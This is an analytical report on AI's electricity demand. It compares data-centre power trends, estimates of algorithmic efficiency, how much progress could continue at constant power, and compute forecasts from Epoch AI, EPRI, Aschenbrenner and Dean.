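The two Colossus sites show a similar trend. Colossus 1 had 1.39 kW of IT power for each H100's worth of computing, and Colossus 2 has about 0.86 kW, a gain of about 60% in computing per watt in 16 months. This evidence is not fully independent, because Epoch AI calculates a site's power from its chips' specifications when it knows them. The gain also depends on which chips a company uses. New Carlisle, which opened with Amazon's own Trainium 2 chips, had 1.32 kW for the same amount of computing in March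 2026, barely better than Colossus 1 a year earlier.

OpenAI's total capacity grew faster than that of the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

None of this directly tests the forecast for the largest training run, because a company can split a site between several jobs. New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would be about 1.2 GW with cooling, using Epoch AI's usual allowance for large cloud companies. The forecast implies a largest run of about 340 to 570 MW by November 2026, so the biggest sites already have room for larger runs than that.

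Plans for 2028 also fit the forecast. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of that year, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. But the ten-month doubling trend points to almost 3.9 GW of IT power by then. Epoch AI's list of sites may still grow, because it includes only projects under construction, and its *AI data centers* says the largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years. So the list can't yet show whether anyone will build enough for a run of 4 GW or more in 2030.

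Total AI power capacity has exceeded the 2025 forecast. Epoch AI's later estimate of 30 GW for the end of 2025 is three times EPRI's starting figure of 10 GW. Real growth explains much of the difference. The world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, so with a 40% efficiency gain, power demand roughly doubled to about 21 GW. The remaining gap is probably because the newer estimate covers more chip makers, allows more for overhead, and assumes that every chip sold is running at full power.

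Starting from 30 GW, capacity would need to grow by only 35% a year to pass 100 GW by the end of 2029. In July 2026, Ostrovsky projected that the United States alone would reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, twice what EPRI had expected a year earlier.

### Spreading a training run over several sites

A 10 GW training run would need more electricity than any US power plant can generate, since the largest has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could get around this limit by dividing the run between data centres in different places. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange updates over fibre-optic cable to keep the copies identical.

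Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Greater distances add delay, but EPRI judged that even sites thousands of miles apart could stay synchronised in principle. A study listed on Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Each site would need about 830 MW, roughly the size of the Abilene data centre today. According to the study, developers will probably build individual sites of several gigawatts before they spread training this widely, since that avoids extra cables and engineering as long as large sites are available.

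Distributed training reduces the power needed at any one site, but not the total. The chips do the same number of operations and use the same energy for each, and they may use slightly more electricity if they have to wait for updates from distant sites. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the largest runs would need 5 GW across several linked sites by 2027. That would far exceed the forecast for a single run, but would not require a site larger than those now under construction.

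### Training, experiments and inference

The total computing capacity implied by a large training run depends on how companies divide their computing between training, experiments and inference. A projection cited by EPRI suggests that all training in 2030 could take about five times as much computation as that year's largest run. If that run lasts 200 days, training would use an average of about 2.7 times the run's power over the year (5 × 200 ÷ 365).

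If training also accounted for roughly a third of AI's power use, as it did in 2025, AI as a whole would use, on average, about 8 times as much power as the largest run. A 4 GW run would then imply a total of 33 GW, and a 16 GW run about 130 GW. The forecasts for the largest run and for worldwide capacity are therefore broadly compatible.

These totals would change considerably if power were split differently between training and other uses. In 2022, Facebook researchers reported that 70% of the company's AI power capacity went to inference, 20% to training and 10% to experiments. If training used 20% of capacity, the same two training runs would correspond to totals of 55 GW and about 220 GW. Facebook's figures may predate its work on very large language models, and the balance varies between companies. OpenAI was expected to spend $3 billion on computation for training in 2024, $2 billion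 on inference and $1 billion on research.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have increased the computation needed for inference. EPRI did not expect inference to displace training, because a better-trained model can often reach the same answer with less computation, and that saving matters more the more the model is used. But if training runs stopped growing while more people used AI, inference would make up a larger share of demand and could keep the total rising.

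The split between training and inference also affects where companies need power. A training run needs many chips working closely together, while separate data centres can each answer different users' requests. Large clusters are too expensive to leave idle, so when a training run ends, the owner uses the chips for experiments, inference or training another model. A site's yearly electricity use therefore depends more on its capacity than on the length of any one run.

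## How much AI progress could happen without more energy?

If AI's electricity supply stopped growing, AI would probably keep improving, but at a fifth to two-thirds of its recent pace. New chips would still do more work per joule, and researchers would still find ways to get more capability from each unit of computation. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much researchers depend on growing computing power to find better methods.

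### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how much training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. The name is slightly misleading, because the measure also includes gains from better training data.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula in which a model's errors fall with its size, amount of training data and year of publication. They treated the effect of the year, after allowing for size and data, as algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a nearly 3-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or from about 5-fold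 to 1.8-fold a year.

This covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as the training that produces reasoning models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed this relationship:

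**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three Meta families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), since models in the same family share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This factor depends heavily on k. It is 4 if k is estimated from Llama 2 alone and 20 from Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

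Estimates are higher still for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each capability level. Between 2023 and 2025 this minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level, and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A commenter on the full post objected that developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the benchmarks, and the author accepted this as an important limitation.

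Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all stages of training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
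| MIRI | Catch-up | 20× | 2–200× |

The narrowest of these ranges may be too narrow. Recalculating the 2024 estimate with updated data widened its interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Epoch AI also reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the 2024 method could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, because it treats every developer as equally skilled at any given date. Other estimates are closer to the lowest figure in the table. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

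The catch-up figures are a poor guide to what the best models could do without more power. Much catch-up comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute. The usual figures leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A developer trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to distil from.

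Still, the best model at any moment is not always the one trained with the most compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI probably used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI did. A month of progress is a less plausible explanation, because a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to about 240-million-fold a year.

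### Energy per task

The energy AI needs for tasks it can already do has fallen about as fast as the catch-up estimates suggest. The IEA finds that the electricity needed per AI task has recently dropped at least tenfold a year. If better chips account for a factor of 1.4, software and smaller models must account for the remaining factor of about 7.

A simple text query to an AI model now typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time. If AI handled every conventional internet search as a simple text query, those searches would use under 4 TWh a year, or less than 1% of the electricity data centres use.

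### Progress at constant power

The efficiency estimates make it possible to calculate roughly what would happen if AI's total power stopped growing. The calculation needs six assumptions:

- Companies keep dividing AI's power between training, experiments and inference as they do now.
- They keep replacing old chips with new ones, so computation per joule rises 1.4-fold a year.
- Training runs don't get any longer.
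- If power had kept growing, training compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the historical range.
- Algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold a year, however much computing power developers have.
- Every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability.

At constant power, effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year, compared with 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 on trend. Because each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of capability, the rate of capability growth is proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor. Capability would rise at ln 4.2 ÷ ln 13.5 = 55% of its trend rate.

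| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute at constant power | Effective compute on trend | Share of trend rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4× | 4.5× | 22% |
| 2× | 2.8× | 9× | 47% |
| 3× | 4.2× | 13.5× | 55% |
| 6× | 8.4× | 27× | 65% |
| 10× | 14× | 45× | 69% |

At 55% of the trend rate, the Epoch Capabilities Index would gain about 8 points a year instead of 14 or 15. METR's time horizon would double every 7.6 months instead of every 4.2. Five years at constant power would produce roughly the same improvement as 2.8 years at the trend rate.

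The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues allows a similar calculation on its own capability scale. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress would have added about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. Chips that improve 1.4-fold a year would add 0.06, for a total of 0.36, or 65% of the trend. This matches the table's result for a 6-fold gain, but it isn't independent evidence, because the paper calculates algorithmic quality as the part of capability that compute doesn't explain, so the parts have to add up. Its range for the algorithmic part is also wide, from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

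The assumption about chips is realistic for the largest training runs, which use the newest hardware, but optimistic for AI as a whole, because companies keep chips for several years. The assumption most likely to fail is that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without growing compute.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

Some algorithmic improvements save the same proportion of compute in training runs of any size, while others save more as runs get larger. If most progress comes from the second kind, then much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress comes from growing compute, and would slow if compute growth slowed.

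In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute various improvements save by training small models with and without them. They compared the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most language models now use, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Most other improvements, such as better ways of adjusting a model during training, each saved less than half the compute, and their value hardly changed with scale.

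They then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year.

| Source of the gain | Factor at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to early Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× |

The switch to the Transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms, and the gains from both depend on the size of the training run. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the size of a 2023 run, all the improvements together may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including energy limits, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

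They also show how a measured rate of progress can mislead. Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model for each word. Its advantage over an LSTM, an older design, grows by 63% a year as training runs grow. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold at any scale, so a developer already using Transformers doesn't benefit from the growing lead over LSTMs.

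The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while leading models have hundreds of billions or more. The results for 2023 therefore rest on extending trend lines across several orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test improvements in training data, and they don't cover reasoning models, which came later. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale. AI companies have spent heavily on data. Surge AI, one of their suppliers, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

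Another argument is that researchers would have fewer chances to discover improvements if training runs stopped growing, because some ideas only work in large models. Training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but it became very important with models the size of GPT-4. Researchers can't always tell from a small experiment whether an idea will work in a large model. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale.

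This means 55% is probably too high if the algorithmic gain is 3-fold a year, but it doesn't refute the constant-power calculation. Compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year as chips improved, and researchers would not yet have tried every idea that works at the existing scale.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made the opposite assumption: that algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute. In their model, improvements get harder to find over time, so researchers need ever more experiments to keep up the same pace. Algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the growth in compute for experiments. Their equation for the time horizon, with all growth rates in logarithms, is:

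**growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)**

Since both terms in the brackets are proportional to the growth in compute, halving that growth halves the growth in the time horizon.

To check part of this, they compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute along nearly straight lines with similar slopes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after correcting for each model's balance of size and data. This supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which matters just as much for the forecast.

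They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be 7 years, because the 80% horizon is further behind and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Delays would be even longer if returns to compute are diminishing, and there is weak evidence from the Llama and Qwen models that they are. In that case, a one-week time horizon would arrive 7 years late instead of 2.

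The specific dates are out of date because the forecast extended a trend in which time horizons doubled every 7 months, and they have since grown faster. But the proportional rule can still be applied to constant power. On a log scale, compute growth of 1.4-fold a year is 22% of the 4.5-fold trend, so time horizons would also grow at 22% of their trend rate.

Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version in which algorithmic progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on compute. Halving the growth in compute would then slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. If power stayed constant and staff grew 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, time horizons would grow at about a third of their trend rate.

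The table shows when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, or about 167 hours of work, under each assumption. It starts from the 12-hour time horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and supposes that the electrical power used by AI stopped growing then.

| Assumption | Share of trend rate | Doubling time | One-month horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power keeps growing | 100% | 4.2 months | Mid-2027 |
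| Constant power, algorithms improve 6× a year | 65% | 6.5 months | Early 2028 |
| Constant power, algorithms improve 3× a year | 55% | 7.6 months | Mid-2028 |
| Constant power, algorithms depend on compute and staff | 33% | 13 months | Early 2030 |
| Constant power, algorithms depend on compute alone | 22% | 19 months | Early 2032 |

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. A halt in power growth in February 2026 would have taken a year or more to affect new models, because developers could have kept doing larger training runs on the capacity they already had. The differences between the rows are more reliable than any single date. Constant power would delay the milestone by less than a year on the most favourable assumption and by more than four years on the least favourable.

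### Whether AI researchers could make up the difference

The model by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that AI systems cannot do enough research themselves to speed up algorithmic progress without extra compute. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly compensate. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, a level that the best models were approaching by early 2026.

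For AI progress to stay on trend at constant power, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 9.6 a year (13.5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 3, which is about twice the normal pace on a logarithmic scale. If the normal gain is 6-fold a year, they would have to improve by a factor of 19, or about 1.7 times the normal pace.

AI researchers could help by choosing better experiments, stopping failed ones earlier and writing code that keeps chips busier. They could also work on training data, where progress may depend less on scale. They might also find undiscovered designs that greatly improve performance at the present scale. According to the Epoch AI review, such designs are unlikely to be easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, but the review doesn't rule out that a large number of very capable AI researchers would succeed.

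AI systems that do AI research also run on chips. If power is held constant, the chips they use can't run experiments or serve customers. To be worthwhile, their work would have to raise the value of the remaining experiments by more than the value of the uses it displaced.

The most recent evidence suggests that AI speeds up its own progress, but only to a limited extent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops through which better AI speeds up AI research. By its rough calculation, these loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, though they seem to be getting stronger. Staying on trend at constant power would require only a one-time increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, not self-sustaining acceleration. Even so, nobody has shown that the pace of AI research can double without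 more compute.

### Why efficiency has not reduced demand

Holding power constant is a thought experiment, because companies have used efficiency gains to do more with AI instead of using less electricity. Economists call this the rebound effect. When something becomes cheaper, people do more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving.

According to the IEA, energy per task fell at least tenfold a year, while in 2025 electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% and the number of users tripled. If inference kept the same share of that electricity, AI must have done at least 15 times as much work for users, counted in tasks of the same difficulty, or about five times as much per user.

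Heavier tasks can account for much of this. According to the IEA, generating video, reasoning and carrying out agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as producing simple text. Suppose a service handles only simple text requests, and then one in a hundred becomes an agent task that uses 1,000 times as much energy. The average energy per request rises 11-fold, which more than cancels a year of tenfold efficiency gains.

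Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. But reasoning models need more electricity for inference, which uses up part of the saving in training. This is another reason to treat the constant-power results as optimistic, since they assume that inference never takes power away from training.

Rebound, in the strict sense, is only the extra use caused by lower costs, so it accounts for only part of the growth. People also use AI more because it has become more capable, or because their employers have started paying for it. If efficiency gains slowed, use that depends on falling costs would level off, while use that comes from better models could keep growing and would need more electricity for each task.

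In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), Kim, Ahn and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST tried to separate these influences for the United States. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates how the economy, energy supply and climate affect one another. The sector's electricity use equals the amount of computation times the energy per FLOP. Demand for computation depends on people's incomes and the price of computation.

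In the baseline, energy per FLOP never improves. AI data centres in the United States then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, when they take roughly 10% of the country's electricity. The other cases change one assumption at a time:

- **Rapid efficiency gains.** Computation per joule doubles every 2.34 years until 2035. Electricity demand falls so low that the team calls the result implausible and treats it as a stress test.
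- **Slow efficiency gains.** Efficiency improves by roughly 180% a decade. Demand is lower than in the baseline, but by much less.
- **Stronger or weaker response to price.** Electricity demand changes by no more than 5% either way.
- **Stronger response to income.** In the baseline, a 1% rise in income raises demand for computation by 2.5%. Raising this to 3.5% increases electricity demand in the middle of the century by about 150%.

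Kim and colleagues conclude that rising incomes matter far more than prices, and that demand will outgrow efficiency if efficiency gains slow or stop. But their price test is little help in judging the rebound effect, because they held energy per FLOP fixed, which left little to push the price of computation down. They also took their estimates of how people respond to prices and incomes from studies of other digital services, not from data on AI.

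The rapid case amounts to an efficiency gain of about 34% a year, slightly below the recent 40% for leading chips. Its result is implausible because demand for computation grows so slowly in the model. With energy per FLOP fixed, the baseline figures imply that computation grows by only about 3.5% a year between 2030 and 2050, whereas the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The model describes a mature industry whose customers buy a little more each year as they get richer, and it leaves out the competition among developers to build larger models, which has driven much of the recent growth.

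*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) does include that competition for capability, in a theoretical model where a government builds renewable power and an AI developer decides how capable a system to build. If capability rises almost in proportion to compute, and customers pay much more for the best system, the developer builds the most capable system it can and gives little weight to energy costs. New renewable power then supports more computing and replaces less fossil fuel. If extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements, energy costs start to limit what the developer builds. More efficient chips would have much the same effect as cheaper power, since both lower the cost of reaching a given capability. On this account, efficiency gains will reduce AI's electricity use only when larger AI models stop being worth their cost.

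## What do forecasts of AI computing assume about energy supply?

Most forecasts of AI computing assume that enough electricity will be available. Some extend a capability trend over time without accounting for power. Others calculate how many gigawatts the chips will need, but don't check whether anyone can supply them. A few treat supply as a limit, and some economic models treat power as another input that investors can buy. None of them assumes that the world's total primary energy supply has to grow.

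### Trends drawn against time

The simplest forecasts plot AI capability against the date and extend the line. METR did this in its 2025 paper on long software tasks and predicted that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take a person a month. In June 2026, Anthropic extended a similar line and wrote that if the trend held, in 2027 AI systems could manage tasks that take a person weeks.

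Forecasts that extrapolate past trends use the date as a proxy for everything that changed over time, including chips, staff, methods and electricity. Over the years METR's trend covers, the electrical power used by the largest training runs grew about 2.2-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it about 50 times, from the 150 MW of Grok 3's site to nearly 8 GW. Extending METR's trend to 2030 therefore means assuming that this much power will be available, or that something else will make up for the shortfall.

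METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend in time horizons somewhat, but the extrapolation has no term for compute or power. A shortage of either would show up only later, when the forecast turned out to be wrong. The forecast could be far too high, because if power stayed constant, time horizons would grow at only a fifth to two-thirds of their trend rate.

### Forecasts that calculate the power needed

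Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known projection of AI's power needs in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the power demand of the largest AI cluster to grow tenfold every two years, from about 10 MW in 2022 to 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. A 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States generates.

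His figure for 2026 was accurate, since Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had reached about 1,037 MW by November. His later figures look too high. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will be around 5.5 GW in late 2028, not the 10 GW he forecast.

Aschenbrenner projects tenfold growth in power demand every two years, or 3.2-fold a year, well above the historical 2.2-fold for the largest training runs. He assumes about 1 kW for each H100's worth of computing throughout, so his projection includes no gains in chip efficiency. If efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year from 2024, the same amount of computing would need about 13 GW in 2030, which is within the 4 to 16 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI forecast for the largest training run.

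Aschenbrenner also argued that US natural gas could power a 100 GW cluster if the government eased its rules. Epoch AI noted that experts disagree about this, and that the head of NextEra, the largest US electricity company, saw pipeline construction as a possible obstacle.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) starts from chip factories instead of clusters. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass humans by the end of 2027. Dean expected makers of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the two most strained parts of the supply chain, to double their capacity each year. After allowing for harder manufacturing, he estimated that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year. He also expected computing power per unit of chip area to grow 1.35-fold a year. Together, these rates give about 2.25-fold yearly growth in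 the world's stock of AI computing power.

He then multiplied the chips by the power each would need.

| End of year | World stock in H100s | Power per H100 of computing | Power for all AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.3 kW | 5 GW |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 1.0 kW | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 18 million | 0.75 kW | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million | 0.70 kW | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million | 0.55 kW | 62 GW |

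The totals for the last three years are higher than the stock multiplied by the power per H100, probably because older, less efficient chips are still running. Dean forecasts that about 50 GW of the 2027 total will be in the United States and that the leading AI company will have about 10 GW.

This calculation does not adjust for an electricity shortage. If electricity companies could deliver only 40 GW in 2027, the forecast would still show the equivalent of 100 million H100s in use. Dean does compare the result with supply, expecting total US generating capacity to rise from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW and putting AI's share at around 3.5%.

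That percentage understates the task, because power stations don't run at full capacity all the time. In 2023, US stations had about 1,200 GW of capacity but produced 477 GW on average. At full load, 50 GW would be about 10% of that output. If the extra 70 GW of capacity also ran at 40% on average, it would supply 28 GW. Over the same period, AI's US demand would rise by about 40 GW at full load, or 25 GW at an average load of 60%. AI would therefore need nearly all of the new supply, unless existing power stations ran for more hours.

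In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project says that energy is not a big obstacle by 2027 or 2028, because chips are scarcer and the United States can probably put together enough power capacity to run them. It adds that this depends on its short timeline, and that China's advantage in energy would matter more if the decisive period came in the 2030s. The project's later forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Taken literally, that condition covers power as well as research, so a delay in building power stations would violate it without showing that the forecast was wrong.

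Growth in AI computing has been close to Dean's forecast so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while Dean expected yearly production to grow 2.2- to 2.4-fold. His power figures have been less accurate. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for the chips sold as of 2025 is twice Dean's figure for that year and slightly above his figure for 2026. Some of the difference arises because the two count overhead differently, but the power Dean assumes per chip also looks low. xAI's Colossus 2 uses about 0.86 kW for each H100's worth of computing before cooling, compared with his 0.70 kW for 2026 with cooling included.

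Dean's forecast also shows how one company's computing can grow faster than the world's energy use for AI. He expected the leading company's computing to grow 3.4-fold a year, partly because its share of the world's AI chips would rise from between 5% and 10% to between 15% and 20%. Moving existing chips from one user to another doesn't require new power stations. Leading companies' share has grown roughly as he expected. By his estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 11% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI puts their share in 2025 at 20% to 30%. A company can't keep growing this way indefinitely, because its share can't exceed 100%.

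In 2025, Anthropic predicted that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. It warned that the US energy system was not equipped to provide this power, and set out what the federal government could do without new laws. Anthropic had an interest in making the need look urgent because it needs the power itself, but its figure is close to Dean's independent estimate.

In its 2025 work on AI supercomputers, Epoch AI began to examine whether electricity supply could meet projected demand. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, it projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. Epoch AI thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, but it was less sure about the power because no existing industrial site uses anything close to 9 GW. It suggested that companies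 might have to spread the work over several sites.

### Epoch AI's test of supply in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about 4-fold a year despite four possible limits: electrical power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the unavoidable waiting time in a computation). Six years of such growth would take the largest training run from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030. A model trained at that scale would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 in scale.

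Epoch AI first estimated how much power a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need. The run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1.7 kW each, those chips needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

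A developer could power a single data centre site by building next to a power station or by drawing on the local grid. Amazon had contracted for up to 960 MW for a site next to a 2.5 GW nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Two electricity companies challenged the deal and wanted to cap it at 300 MW, arguing that it let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. At least 27 US power plants were larger than 2.5 GW, but their owners had probably promised much of the output to other customers. The most recent plants above 3 GW had taken about five years to build, so Epoch AI thought it unlikely that any planned plant could support a neighbouring data centre of more than 3 GW by 2030.

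Epoch AI estimated that the grid could supply 1 to 5 GW to a single training site, enough for a run of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. It looked at Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centres shared about 5 GW of capacity and local electricity companies' plans implied about 10 GW by 2030. A single site was unlikely to get as much power as the whole region. NextEra's head had said that places suitable for a 1 GW site existed but that one for 5 GW would be hard to find. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus that might reach 5 GW. At that power, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take more than 300 days.

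**Power across a network of sites.** Here the estimate depended on how much of the country's data-centre capacity one company could gather for one run:

1. US data centres drew a little over 20 GW on average and used about half of their rated capacity, so their total capacity was about 40 GW.
2. At 15% growth a year, in line with forecasts by electricity companies and analysts, capacity would reach about 90 GW in 2030.
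3. Data centres that don't run AI would grow by 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW. This would leave 30 GW for AI.
4. The largest company might have a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into a single training run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW.

Epoch AI allowed for uncertainty in each step and gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The range is wide largely because AI gets only the capacity that other data centres don't use, so a modest change in the growth of total capacity greatly changes how much is left for AI. The same arithmetic shows this for other growth rates.

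| Yearly growth in US data-centre capacity | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 12 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 34 GW | 9 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 61 GW | 16 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 134 GW | 35 GW |

Distant sites also have to exchange updates during training. Epoch AI assumed an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre, on which each exchange would take at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run could still fit about 240 million exchanges, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP. The fibre's capacity would allow at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so power would probably limit a network before communication did.

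A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need chips equivalent to almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, with packaging and memory limiting growth. In its middle estimate, chips equivalent to 100 million H100s could go to training in 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

The limit on data was the least certain. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the indexed web held about 500 trillion. Training a suitably larger model on all of that text would use about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, and adding pictures, video and audio could raise that limit. Epoch AI left out data that AI systems generate. Such data might remove the limit but would require more computation.

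Latency matters because a model's layers run one after another, and each batch of data has to finish before the next update can begin. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so the total delay grows even if chips are unlimited.

| Limit | Largest possible training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across a network | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
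| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would most likely be the first constraint, followed by chips. The table also shows that with only 1 GW of power, the largest run in 2030 would be about 10^28 FLOP. Training compute would then have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2024 instead of 4-fold.

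Power supply could exceed the ceiling. Epoch AI assumed that supply would grow no faster than electricity companies and analysts were forecasting, and they were forecasting how much it would grow, not the most it could. Epoch AI called this assumption conservative. It also thought that, with three to five years' notice, power might be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power stations and only a few can make advanced chips. The United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

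The simulation behind the ranges appears to contain a mistake. Epoch AI reasoned that developers would train for longer if power were scarce, but the published settings link long training runs with fast growth in power. If this link is backwards, the range is too wide at both ends, though correcting it would hardly move the middle.

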